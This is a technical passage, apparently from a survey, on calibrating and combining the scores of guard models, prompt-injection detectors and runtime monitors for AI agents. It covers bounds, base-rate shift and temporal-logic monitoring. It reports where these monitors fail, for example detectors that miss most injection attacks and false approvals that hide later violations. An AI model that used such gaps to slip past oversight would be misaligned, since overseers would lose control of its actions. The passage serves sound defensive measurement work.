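Fedorova and colleagues tested this remedy on their predictor of correct answers. They had a language model answer diagnostic questions about the written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, and used the answers as additional groups, which are much like the outputs of other detectors. Adding these groups reduced the Brier error on new cases by 4.5% to 15.0% across four question-answering benchmarks, compared with calibrating by topic alone. It also reduced the error in an experiment on detecting unsafe responses. But Fedorova and colleagues prove that additional groups can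 lower the error only if they carry information about the predictor's mistakes that the existing groups lack.

Labels are often scarce, and *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) describes methods that need fewer of them. One method needs only a sample of confirmed positives, a sample of unlabelled cases and the base rate. Suppose that 10% of all messages contain personal data, and that 30% of the confirmed examples fall in a group that makes up 6% of all messages. The frequency of personal data in that group is then 0.1 × 0.3 / 0.06 = 50%, so an average A-score of 0.2 there would be far too low. The method assumes that the confirmed examples are representative of all messages with personal data. If reviewers see only messages that A's detector has flagged, the examples won't include the ones it missed.

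## How calibration errors carry through

Real detectors' scores are not perfectly jointly calibrated. To see how these errors affect each method's result, consider a group of messages with the same pair of scores. Let a and b be the true frequencies of A and B in that group, and suppose that A's score differs from a by at most e₁ and B's score differs from b by at most e₂. A detector's ECE can't serve as e₁ because it is an average, and the error in a particular group can be larger.

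### Absolute errors

Write â and b̂ for the two scores. The error in their product is:

âb̂ − ab = (â − a) × b̂ + a × (b̂ − b)

Neither b̂ nor a can exceed 1, so the product's error is at most e₁ + e₂. The exact worst case is slightly smaller, e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂, and occurs when both facts are certain and both scores are too low. The Łukasiewicz "and" adds the scores and subtracts 1, so its error is also at most e₁ + e₂, and it reaches that limit whenever both scores err in the same direction and the result stays above zero. The minimum is off by at most the larger of e₁ and e₂, because if neither score changes by more than that, the smaller of the two can't either.

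In the running example, errors of 0.1 have these effects:

| | Correct scores (0.7, 0.4) | Both too high (0.8, 0.5) | Both too low (0.6, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Łukasiewicz "and" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |

The limits compare each method's result with what the same method would give if the scores were correct. A wrong assumption about dependence causes a separate error. If the second example table is correct, 35% of these messages break the rule. The product of the two low scores, 0.18, is then 0.17 too low, with 0.10 of the error coming from the scores and 0.07 from ignoring the covariance. The product of the two high scores is only 0.05 too high, because the two errors partly cancel. The minimum's robustness to score errors therefore doesn't show that it gives the right probability.

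With more conditions, the error in the product or the Łukasiewicz "and" is at most the sum of the errors in the scores, and the error in the minimum is still at most the largest of those errors. The same limits hold for the matching versions of "or". If ten scores are each off by 0.05, the product can be off by 0.40.

### Relative errors

Multiplying scores also multiplies their relative errors. If four scores are each 20% too low, their product is 59% too low (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41), and if they are each 20% too high, it is more than twice what it should be (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

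Suppose a rule has four independent conditions, each with a true probability of 0.5, and every detector outputs 0.4. The absolute error in the product is less than 0.04, but an operator would expect 25,600 violations in a million such messages when there are 62,500.

The minimum would be only 20% too low here. The Łukasiewicz "and" can wrongly fall to 0. For example, two true probabilities of 0.55 give 0.1, but two scores of 0.5 give 0. Relative errors also don't build up when any one of several rare violations is enough to break the policy, because the probabilities then roughly add, and a sum of terms that are each 20% too low is itself 20% too low.

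### Intervals for the scores

The Fréchet bounds can take these errors into account directly. Suppose we know only that A's true frequency lies between a₁ and a₂, and B's between b₁ and b₂. The bounds rise when either probability rises, so the lower ends give the lower bound and the upper ends give the upper bound:

max(0, a₁ + b₁ − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a₂, b₂)

max(a₁, b₁) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a₂ + b₂)

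With errors of up to 0.1, the probability of A lies between 0.6 and 0.8 and that of B between 0.3 and 0.5. The interval for "A and B" widens from 0.1 to 0.4 to an interval of 0 to 0.5. The interval for "not A" is 0.2 to 0.4, since each bound is 1 minus the opposite bound for A. In a linear programme for a longer formula, the equation w₁ + w₂ = 0.7 becomes 0.6 ≤ w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0.8.

Developers can get such intervals from labelled cases. If 140 of 200 labelled messages with an A-score near 0.7 contain personal data, the usual 95% interval for the true frequency is about 0.64 to 0.76. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, so for a policy with 16 propositions, the chance that at least one interval is wrong could be as high as 16 × 5% = 80%. To be 95% sure of all 16 without assuming anything about how their errors depend on each other, developers need a 99.7% interval for each, which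 is about one and a half times as wide.

### The confidence composition framework

Ruchkin and colleagues use monitors to check the assumptions behind a safety proof while a machine runs. Developers calibrate each monitor with Platt scaling, using only data for that monitor's assumption. If the proof needs both assumptions A₁ and A₂, one way to combine their monitors' scores, M₁ and M₂, is to multiply them. Ruchkin and colleagues looked for a limit on the average error of the combined score, rather than the error for one pair of scores.

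The bound for the product requires that:

- the monitors' maximum calibration errors are at most e₁ and e₂
- among moments with the same product, A₁ and A₂ are independent
- given a monitor's own output, the product carries no further information about that monitor's assumption
- among moments with the same product, neither monitor's output varies more than it does overall

The ECE of the product is then at most the larger of 4e₁e₂ and:

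√(Var M₁ × Var M₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂

If both monitors are perfectly calibrated, the square root remains. For outputs with a standard deviation of 0.3 each, it is 0.09.

Even with perfectly calibrated monitors and independent assumptions, the bound isn't zero, because the second condition requires independence among all moments with the same product, rather than for each pair of outputs. Suppose the monitors output (0.9, 0.4) in half of the moments when the product is 0.36, and (0.4, 0.9) in the other half. Each assumption then holds in 65% of these moments. If the assumptions are independent among these moments, as the second condition requires, both hold in 0.65² ≈ 42% of them, not 36%. If they are instead independent for each pair of outputs, both hold in exactly 36%, but the second condition fails. Ruchkin and colleagues report that their condition was approximately true in their experiments.

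The square root is also smallest for uninformative monitors. If two calibrated monitors always output the base rate, their scores have no variance, so the bound is zero.

The framework scores the probability that all is well, so its scores are conservative if they are not too high, whereas a violation probability is conservative if it is not too low. As another method, Ruchkin and colleagues suggest squaring the product of two monitors' outputs to be safer. Each output is at least as high as the product, so if the monitors are calibrated and the product is x, each assumption has a probability of at least x, and the two together have a probability of at least x². A product of 0.9 therefore guarantees a probability of at least 0.81, but a product of 0.5 guarantees only 0.25. Squaring a violation probability would make it less cautious, so the equivalent step is to square the probability that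 all is well and subtract the result from 1.

They tested the methods on two simulated machines. One was an underpowered car that has to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps, and the other was an underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. In both, one assumption concerned the machine's state (and, for the car, its sensor noise), and the other concerned whether it moved as the model predicted. For example, the underwater vehicle had a one-in-three chance of a stuck fin. The ECE for "both assumptions hold", averaged over 20 random splits of the data, was:

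| | Mountain car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.087 | 0.109 |
| Squared product | 0.092 | 0.218 |
| Weighted average | 0.349 | 0.212 |
| Logistic regression on both outputs | 0.049 | 0.070 |

The weighted average did badly, as expected when both assumptions have to hold. Its bound is never below 0.5. Logistic regression, a learned combiner, did best, but it needs labels for the conjunction on cases that also have the monitors' outputs.

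The product's measured error was 0.087, well below the guaranteed bound. The car's monitors had maximum calibration errors of 0.157 and 0.322, which put the bound above 0.52 even before adding the variance term. For system design, the theorem is therefore more useful as a list of conditions to check than as a forecast of the error.

Squaring worked for the underwater vehicle, where it reduced the largest overestimate in any bin from 0.196 to below zero, though the ECE doubled. For the car, it reduced the largest overestimate only from 0.207 to 0.204, because the overconfidence was in outputs above 0.9, which squaring hardly changes.

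### Measured calibration of guard models

Simulated vehicles with two purpose-built monitors are a favourable case, and guard models are usually less well calibrated. In the 2024 audit by Liu and colleagues, the lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge). WildGuard's ECE ranged from 4.4% on one set of prompts to 33.8% on another. On responses to jailbreaks, it ranged from 9.2% to 37.3% depending on which chatbot wrote them. The samples were small, but the results suggest that an operator who replaces the chatbot should recheck the guard's calibration.

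Temperature scaling helped little in that audit. Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on one small benchmark, XSTest, and applied it to the others. WildGuard's average calibration error for prompts went from 14.4% to 14.0%, Llama Guard 3's stayed at 16.1%, and MD-Judge's average for responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Hu, who reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 or more, fitted each temperature on a random half of the same pool of items used for testing. The models also differed, but the most likely explanation is that Hu's test items resembled the ones used for fitting.

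Several studies from 2026 tested newer systems or used harder conditions. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that estimate whether a guardrail's verdict is correct, using 13 datasets held out from training. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text containing instructions meant to hijack an AI application. The detectors included Jev, a model trained to output calibrated probabilities instead of text, and Meta's Prompt Guard 2.

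| Study | What it measured | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* | A guard that outputs only a label | 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling |
| Hu | Four guards, averaged over six benchmarks | 8% to 18% |
| Lek and colleagues | Thirteen guards, averaged over seven benchmarks | 9% to 26% |
| *CorrectGuard* | The best estimator of a guardrail's correctness | 21% |
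| Lan and colleagues | Jev on prompt injection | 54% |
| Lan and colleagues | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) on prompt injection | 82%, or 57% after temperature scaling |

The values in the last two rows are high because the detectors missed most of the attacks. Prompt Guard 2 missed 93% of them and gave those it missed an average attack probability of about 1%. Temperature scaling raised that average to 29%, which is less wrong, but the detector still missed the same attacks.

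A newer guard can be worse calibrated than its predecessor. In the comparison by Lek and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 had an average ECE of 9.5% and its successor, Llama Guard 4, had 12.7%. Measurements of the same guard also differ. Lek and colleagues found an ECE of 12.7% for WildGuard on the benchmark BeaverTails, where Liu and colleagues had found 23.2%. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports an average of 16.1% for the original Llama Guard on prompts, compared with 28.5% in the 2024 audit, although the two used partly different benchmarks. Differences in prompt templates, data splits or binning could explain such gaps. Published figures therefore give only a rough idea of e₁ and e₂, and an operator who needs these values should measure them on the system's own traffic.

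The way a system obtains scores can also add errors. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) audited seven models that, like Jev, return probabilities for a list of questions. The software that ran them also returned a field called "confidence", which was a rescaling of the highest probability. For a question with three possible answers and a top probability of 0.896, this field was 0.844. Using it as the probability in a rule's formula would be a mistake.

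Delaunay also found that asking two questions in one request could change the answers. Four of the models gave nearly the same answers, but one changed 15% of its multiple-choice answers and another changed 14% of its yes-or-no answers. This matters for rules with many propositions, because asking about all of them at once is cheaper. If developers calibrate each question separately and then bundle them in production, the calibration may no longer hold.

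### When violations are rarer than in the test data

Benchmarks usually contain far more violations than real traffic does. Half of the items in Hu's benchmark are harmful, and 88% of the test cases in Lan and colleagues' study are attacks. A detector calibrated on such data will give scores that are much too high where violations are rare.

Suppose that a score of 0.9 is calibrated on data where half of the cases are violations. Of the cases with that score, nine are violations for every one that isn't. Since the two kinds are equally common in the data, violations must be nine times as likely as other cases to get this score. For example, 18% of violations and 2% of other cases might get it. Now take 10,000 real messages, of which 1% are violations:

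- 18% of the 100 violations is 18 messages
- 2% of the 9,900 other messages is 198 messages

Of the 216 messages with a score of 0.9, only 18 are violations, so the correct probability is 0.083.

In general, the correct odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones. Here that ratio is (1/99) / 1, so every score's odds shrink by a factor of 99:

| Score, calibrated at a 50% base rate | Correct probability at a 1% base rate |
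|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.083 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 |

The error grows when a rule combines such scores. Suppose that two independent propositions each hold in 1% of real messages, and that both detectors output 0.9 after calibration on balanced data. The product of the scores is 0.81. At the 1% base rate, however, each probability should be about 0.083, so the correct product is about 0.007. The Fréchet interval computed from the original scores runs from 0.8 to 0.9, so it also excludes the correct value.

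Platt scaling can correct this because its second parameter, b, adds a constant to the log-odds, whereas temperature scaling can't because it never moves a score across 0.5. For a shift in the base rate from 50% to 1%, the constant is −ln 99, or about −4.6. Lek and colleagues' guard needs the same correction. It compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" explain a text, and they point out that turning this comparison directly into a probability assumes the labels are equally common.

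The correction requires an estimate of the new base rate. It also assumes that the detector scores violations as a group, and harmless messages as a group, the same way it did in the test data. If users start breaking the rule in ways that the detector doesn't recognise, the factor of nine will be wrong, and adjusting for the base rate won't fix it.

The ECE also changes with the base rate. Hu reports errors separately for harmful and harmless items, so we can calculate bounds on the ECE at other base rates. On the balanced benchmark, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 12.7%. If only 1% of items were harmful, its ECE would be below 7%, but the model would still miss 54% of the harmful ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, which flags most harmless content, the ECE would rise from 37% to about 72%.

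### Small average errors and rare violations

When 1% of messages are violations, a detector that always outputs 0 has an ECE of 1%, lower than any guard in the table above. A detector that always outputs 0.001 has an ECE of 0.9%, but it underestimates the number of violations by a factor of ten. If a rule requires two independent conditions and the probability of each is ten times too low, their product is 100 times too low.

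Binning can hide calibration errors at low scores. Studies often use ten bins of equal width, so all scores below 0.1 share a bin. Suppose half of the messages score 0.001 and have a true frequency of 0.01, and the other half score 0.05 and have a true frequency of 0.041. The average score and the average frequency are both 0.0255, so the measured ECE is zero, even though the first group contains ten times as many violations as its scores imply.

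In a related result, Biswas (2026) proves in *Confidently Wrong* that if a detector misses m violations with high confidence among N cases, those misses can add at most m/N to the ECE, so their effect disappears as harmless cases become more common. One test included 60 harmful instructions hidden in documents and 778 harmless documents. A version of Prompt Guard 2 had an ECE of 0.062 overall, but its scores for the attacks averaged about 0.907 below the ideal score of 1.

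Even a perfectly calibrated detector can have a high value for the second figure, which Biswas calls a calibration error on attacks. A detector that gave all 838 documents the base rate of 0.07 would have an ECE of zero and a value of 0.93 on this measure. The 0.907 therefore shows that the detector gave these attacks low probabilities, which an operator needs to know and can't learn from the ECE of 0.062.

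A direct check for relative errors is to label a random sample of messages and compare the number of violations with the sum of the sample's scores. The sample must be large when violations are rare. At a base rate of 1%, a thousand messages contain about ten violations, and a count of ten is consistent with a true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Estimating the rate to within a fifth of its value takes about a hundred violations, which requires about 10,000 labelled messages.

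## What jointly labelled cases add

The corrections described so far treat each detector separately, so they don't measure how often A and B occur together. Developers can address this by having reviewers decide whether each message in a random sample broke the rule, then adjusting the combined score to match those decisions.

### Labelling the whole rule

Suppose a system multiplies its scores, so that a message scoring 0.7 on one detector and 0.4 on another gets 0.28. If reviewers find that 35 of 100 such messages broke the rule, developers can replace 0.28 with 0.35 without knowing whether the product was too low because of dependence, a miscalibrated detector or both. The labelling is also simpler, since reviewers answer one question about each message instead of one for every proposition.

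The adjusted score is correct on average among messages with the same combined score, but those messages may have different component scores. For example, 0.56 and 0.5 also multiply to 0.28. If only 15% of the messages with those scores break the rule, and they are as common as the messages with 0.7 and 0.4, all of these messages get an adjusted score of 0.25. A regression on the component scores can give the two groups different probabilities. This method had the lowest calibration error in Ruchkin and colleagues' simulations, and *NEXUS* uses a similar design. Its developers fitted a logistic regression on nine features to 240 labelled cases, used another 60 for Platt scaling, and kept 128 for the final test.

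Sixty labels can be enough for Platt scaling because it fits only two parameters. Binning, which replaces the scores in each range with the observed frequency of violations, makes no assumption about the shape of the correction but needs more data. In *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (2021), with 1,000 calibration cases, a method that fitted a curve and then binned its output did better than binning alone, but binning alone did slightly better with larger samples.

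A fitted curve also makes the result harder to check. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that the calibration error of such a curve can't be estimated from data, because almost every case gets its own score and grouping the scores can hide errors within a group. The paper recommends fitting the curve first, then rounding its output to a fixed set of B values, so that we can count how often violations occur at each value. Reaching a calibration error of ε takes on the order of B + 1/ε² cases. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 400 cases for ten values and an error of 0.05.

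### Where the correction stops working

Even on the population that developers sampled, the correction is unreliable for scores that rarely occur. If violations are rare, a random sample may contain only a few high-scoring messages, and errors on them barely affect the ECE. Developers can label extra messages from the sparse ranges. If they choose randomly within each range, the observed frequency there stays unbiased, but they have to reweight the sample to estimate the overall violation rate.

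The correction can also fail when the traffic changes. In a worked example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a shift in the base rate raises the ECE from 0.01 to 0.15 while accuracy drops only modestly, so monitoring accuracy could miss the problem. With combined scores, the dependence can change too. If the customer-service agent starts checking identities before it shares personal data, 15% of the messages with scores of 0.7 and 0.4 might break the rule instead of 35%. Personal data and unverified recipients could remain as common as before, and both detectors perfectly calibrated, so checking the detectors separately would not reveal the change. Developers would need new labels for the whole rule. The guide cites evidence that as few as 50 labelled cases from the new population can restore most of the lost calibration. That won't be enough for rare violations, because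 at a base rate of 1%, a random sample of 50 has a 60% chance of containing none.

A separate problem is that a detector's false-positive rate can change when the language model it reads is updated. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model without changing the probe or threshold. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost exactly as well as before, so a test of ranking would have missed the problem.

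Choosing a new threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to 1% without any new labels. Recalibrating a violation probability also requires stored violations, because the probability depends on how violations score. Since the labels describe the messages, they stay valid when the detector changes. As long as the traffic hasn't changed, developers can run the new detector on the old labelled messages and refit the correction.

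In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes recording which model, prompts, tools and data each piece of evidence depends on. By default, a major change to a critical component invalidates the evidence, and a minor one requires a retest. Nobody has yet tested whether this improves decisions.

Developers can also keep labelling small samples to see whether calibration still holds, but frequent checks produce false alarms. A daily test at the 5% level will raise about 18 a year on average, even if nothing changes. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) proposes a monitor that remains statistically valid however often developers check it.

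### How many cases a rare violation needs

Operators often want to show that a system lets very few violations through. Suppose reviewers label n randomly chosen messages that the system would send and find no violations. If the true violation rate among such messages were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. When that chance is below 5%, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below p. Solving for n gives the figures in *R-BED*:

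| Messages labelled, with no violations | Violation rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 29 | below 0.10 |
| 299 | below 0.01 |
| 2,995 | below 0.001 |

Showing that a rate is below a limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many labels. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts. A model that answers none of them harmfully has a failure rate below about 0.57% on prompts of that kind. This result supports a claim of "below 1%" but not "below 0.1%".

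The formula assumes that the cases are independent and represent the traffic in question. Reviewing 299 rewordings of one message provides much less evidence than reviewing 299 unrelated messages. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds this problem in published evaluations. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, which can't simply be treated as independent trials.

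A good system can also fail the test by chance. If the true violation rate is 0.5%, a sample of 299 messages has a 22% chance of containing no violations, so most tests of this size would fail to show that the rate is below 1%. A plan that allows one violation needs 473 messages. Operators have to choose the plan in advance, because someone who starts with 299, finds a violation and then continues to 473 has given the system two chances to pass.

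The Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact upper limit on the true rate for any number of violations. This limit is the highest rate at which a count this low would still have a 5% chance. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to calculate how many cases a system needs for an 80% chance of passing. Showing that an error rate is below 10% takes 179 cases if the true rate is 5%. Showing this for 50 groups at once takes 450 cases per group. If the true rate is 9% in every group, it takes 13,407 cases per group, because 9% is hard to distinguish from 10%.

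### When only some combinations have been observed together

Sometimes nobody has labels for the whole rule. One team may have labelled messages for personal data and another for unverified recipients. Suppose each team labelled 299 messages and found no positive cases. Each proposition then has a probability below 1%. The best limit on the probability that both hold is also 1%, because they might hold in the same messages. Multiplying the two limits to get 1 in 10,000 is therefore unjustified.

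Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) make the same point about AI agents in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*: if one hidden factor decides every attempt in a run, an agent that passes each of two steps with probability r also passes both with probability r.

Data on pairs can narrow the range considerably. Suppose three components, X, Y and Z, each succeed in 600 of 1,000 tasks. All three could succeed together in anywhere from 0 to 600 tasks. Now suppose we also know that each pair succeeds together in 465 tasks. Y and Z then each succeed in 465 of the 600 tasks where X succeeds. These two sets must overlap in at least 465 + 465 − 600 = 330 tasks, so all three succeed together in between 330 and 465 tasks.

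Bhardwaj and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a guarantee that allows for sampling error:

1. Measure how often each component succeeds, how often each pair succeeds together and, if the data allow, how often each triple does.
2. Put a Clopper–Pearson interval around every frequency, dividing the 5% chance of error among the intervals.
3. Use the linear programme over possible worlds to find the lowest probability that all the components succeed, given that every frequency lies within its interval.

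If all the intervals are correct, the true distribution is among those the programme minimises over, so the minimum can't be higher than the true probability. This holds for any kind of dependence.

They tried the method on 717 retail and financial tasks, each attempted by four AI workers running the same language model. All four succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks. Without using that figure, the programme gave these results:

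| | Singles and pairs | Singles, pairs and triples |
|---|---|---|
| Number of frequencies | 10 | 14 |
| Range if the measured frequencies were exact | 0.508 to 0.557 | 0.527 to 0.534 |
| Guaranteed floor, allowing for sampling error | 0.2455 | 0.4116 |

Adding the triples raised the floor by almost 17 percentage points without any new tasks. Most of the remaining gap comes from the sample size, since exact frequencies would put the floor at 0.527, so more tasks would help. The linear programme is meant for cases where nobody can count the tasks on which all four workers succeeded. Here the workers attempted the same tasks, so that count is possible, and it gives a higher 95% floor of about 0.50.

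For a rule that a message breaks only when all its conditions hold, an operator would want an upper bound instead of a lower bound. The same programme gives this if we maximise instead of minimise. Either bound describes the whole population that developers sampled. To get a bound for messages with particular scores, developers would have to measure the frequencies among those messages.

Adding frequencies doesn't always raise the floor, because each one reduces the share of the 5% available to the others and widens their intervals. Bhardwaj and colleagues also describe a version that divides the 5% among all 14 frequencies from the start. Its floor can't fall when more frequencies enter the programme, but with only the singles and pairs it was slightly lower, at 0.2357. The method also assumes that tasks are independent, though the result wasn't very sensitive to this. Reducing the effective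 sample size by a third, more than the measured correlation between tasks would justify, lowered the floor from 0.4116 to 0.3847.

The number of frequencies grows quickly with the number of propositions. PL-Guard's 16 propositions have 696 singles, pairs and triples, so each interval would need a confidence level of about 99.993%. The number of worlds grows even faster. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) notes that researchers often merge the worlds into groups when a problem is large. This makes the programme smaller but the bounds wider.

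*Estimating Fréchet bounds for validating programmatic weak supervision* (Maia Polo, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2023) gives a related method for when reviewers have not labelled any of the cases that a classifier scored. It uses weak labels, such as those from simple heuristics. The method combines the known relationship between the classifier's inputs and the weak labels with a model of how the weak labels relate to the true ones. This gives a range for the classifier's accuracy, with confidence intervals for both ends. If the model of the labels is wrong, the range shifts in proportion to the model's error.

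### Copulas

Another option is to assume a form for the dependence and fit it to the data. That form can be a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one. Iskandar explains that, by Sklar's theorem, any joint distribution consists of its separate distributions and a copula. Multiplying probabilities amounts to choosing the independence copula.

The Gaussian copula is a common choice for modelling failures that tend to coincide. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses it for the errors of language models. In its simplest form, each component has a hidden score:

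Z = λ × (shared factor) + √(1 − λ²) × (own factor)

All the factors are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. A component succeeds when its score falls below a threshold, which we choose to match its success rate. The shared factor could represent how hard a task is. If λ is 0, the components are independent, so the probability that they all succeed is the product of their success rates. If λ is 1, their successes are nested, so that probability is the lowest of their success rates.

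With two components, we can choose λ to match how often they succeed together, provided that they are not negatively dependent. The copula then just reproduces a number that we have already measured. With three, it also gives a probability that all of them succeed, which the pairs don't determine. Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with three components that each succeed 60% of the time. A Gaussian copula with λ = 0.8 gives each pair a joint success rate of 46.5%, but so does another distribution:

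| Share of tasks | Gaussian copula | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| All three succeed | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| Exactly two succeed | 21.9% | 40.4% |
| Exactly one succeeds | 18.5% | 0% |
| None succeed | 20.4% | 26.5% |

Data on single components and pairs can't distinguish these distributions, however many tasks we observe. If the alternative is the true distribution, fitting the copula gives an estimated success rate of 0.392 instead of the true 0.330.

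A confidence bound doesn't fix this. The usual method estimates the sampling error by resampling the data, then subtracts a margin from the model's estimate. The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the model's error stays at 0.062. With few tasks, the margin may be wide enough to bring the bound below the true value of 0.330. As the number of tasks grows, the bound approaches 0.392, and the chance that it lies below the true value falls to zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the fitted model overestimates the true probability by a fixed amount.

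They also measured how often a nominal 95% bound was correct in 200 simulations at each sample size:

| Tasks | Copula bound, wrong model | Copula bound, right model | Linear programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36% | 95% | 100% |
| 500 | 7% | 96% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 96% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 94% | 100% |

The alternative is a worst case, because its success rate is the lowest that the pairs allow. In practice, a copula's error may be smaller or in the safe direction. In the data on four workers, the frequencies of singles and pairs confined the success rate to a range less than 0.05 wide, so a model that matched them exactly would be off by less than 0.05. But this is known only because someone computed the range. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore use the copula only as a diagnostic. A large gap between its estimate and the guaranteed floor suggests that more combinations are worth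 measuring.

### Choosing a method

The three ways of getting a 95% bound compare as follows:

| | Direct observation | Linear programme | Fitted copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Outcomes for the whole rule | Frequencies of single propositions and some combinations | Usually frequencies of single propositions and pairs |
| Assumptions | Independent cases from the relevant population | The same | The same, and the right form of dependence |
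| Chance that the bound is correct | At least 95% | At least 95%, but the bound is usually looser | About 95% if the model is right; can approach 0% if it is wrong |

Direct observation is the best choice when it is available, but developers have to be sure that they tested all the components on the same cases. Suppose four teams each test one component on their own tasks, and someone puts the results side by side in a spreadsheet. Each row looks like one task with four outcomes, even though the outcomes belong to different tasks. Counting the rows where all four succeeded would give a meaningless bound, and the pair and triple frequencies would be meaningless too. Only the four separate success rates could be used in the linear programme. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software uses the linear programme by default and switches to direct observation only if the user confirms that every component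 ran on the same cases.

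## Rules that cover many steps of an agent's run

So far, each rule has applied to a single message. But an agent may take a hundred steps in a run, calling tools, reading files and writing messages, and some rules concern the order of those steps. For example, whether sending data at step 50 breaks the rule "never send data out before approval" depends on whether someone gave approval earlier, so a detector can't determine this from step 50 alone.

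### From a rule to an automaton

Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". An LTL formula describes a trace, which lists the propositions that hold at each step. The original logic describes infinite traces, but an agent's run ends, so a version for finite traces, LTLf, suits it better. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) notes that these operators constrain the order of events but not the time between them, so a rule such as "within 24 hours of approval" needs an extension, metric temporal logic.

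In LTLf, the approval rule becomes "no sending until approval", with a weak "until" that doesn't require approval ever to come. Software can turn this formula into a small automaton with three states:

- **Waiting**, where every run starts. A step with an approval leads to Approved, and a step that sends data without one leads to Violated. After any other step, the automaton stays in Waiting.
- **Approved**, which is permanent.
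- **Violated**, which is also permanent.

However long the run is, the monitor only has to store the current state.

This works because a run breaks the approval rule at a definite step. A run can't break a rule like "every customer eventually gets an answer" until it ends, because there is still time to comply. Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, notes that traditional monitors can only output "inconclusive" for many such rules, and replaces this output with a prediction and a confidence score.

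### How scores accumulate

If detectors output probabilities instead of definite answers, the monitor has to track the probability of each state. Let a be the score for "this step contains an approval" and s the score for "this step sends data". If all these propositions are independent, both within a step and between steps, the update is:

waiting after = waiting before × (1 − a) × (1 − s)

violated after = violated before + waiting before × (1 − a) × s

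According to *Time to Reason* (2026), existing neurosymbolic methods for LTLf also compile the formula into an automaton and update state values step by step. The paper's own method computes a fuzzy truth value directly from the formula.

The automaton avoids one kind of double counting. Suppose the first step has an approval score of 0.9, no later step contains an approval, and the agent is certain to send data at each of the next 20 steps. The violation probability is 0.1, because all 20 steps depend on the same approval. Treating the steps as independent, each with a 0.1 probability of violation, would give 0.88.

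But the automaton doesn't account for dependence between what happens at different steps. Take a simpler rule, "never send data out", and a run of 100 steps with a calibrated score of 0.01 each. The violation probability for the run could be any of these:

| How the violating steps are distributed | Probability that a run breaks the rule |
|---|---|
| All in the same runs | 0.01 |
| In blocks of ten steps that share one cause | 0.10 |
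| Independently | 0.63 |
| Never more than one per run | 1 |

The top and bottom rows are the Fréchet bounds. In every row, 100 runs contain 100 violating steps on average, but these could all be in one run or spread over all 100.

As with PL-Guard's many weak rules, scores that are each slightly too high can make the total much too high. Approval scores are an exception, because when they are slightly too high, they can make the total much too low. Suppose the approval detector outputs 0.02 for every step, although nobody gives approval. After 100 steps, the automaton's probability for Waiting is at most 0.13, so if the agent then sends data, the monitor will probably miss the violation.

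To keep the violation probability of a 100-step run below 5%, the average score per step has to be below about 0.0005. This figure is almost the same under independence and in the worst case, so dependence hardly matters for such a strict limit. Showing that the scores are correct is difficult. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.0005 takes about 6,000 independent labelled steps with no violations, and steps from the same run aren't independent.

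### Why neighbouring steps are dependent

A misunderstanding or a malicious instruction from an email that is in an agent's context at step 10 is usually still there at step 11. The detector also receives similar text at both steps, so it tends to make the same mistake twice. Because violations and detector errors cluster in this way, an estimate that treats the steps as independent is usually too high for a rule that any single step can break.

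Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, found a repeated misreading of this kind. They applied rules of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval" to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, and used keywords to identify approvals and risky actions. The approval keyword "ack" also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools, and the software misclassified some read-only tools as approvals or financial actions. Such an error recurs whenever an agent uses the tool, and a single false approval can hide every later violation in the run. Correcting the keywords raised the share of successful attacks flagged from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%.

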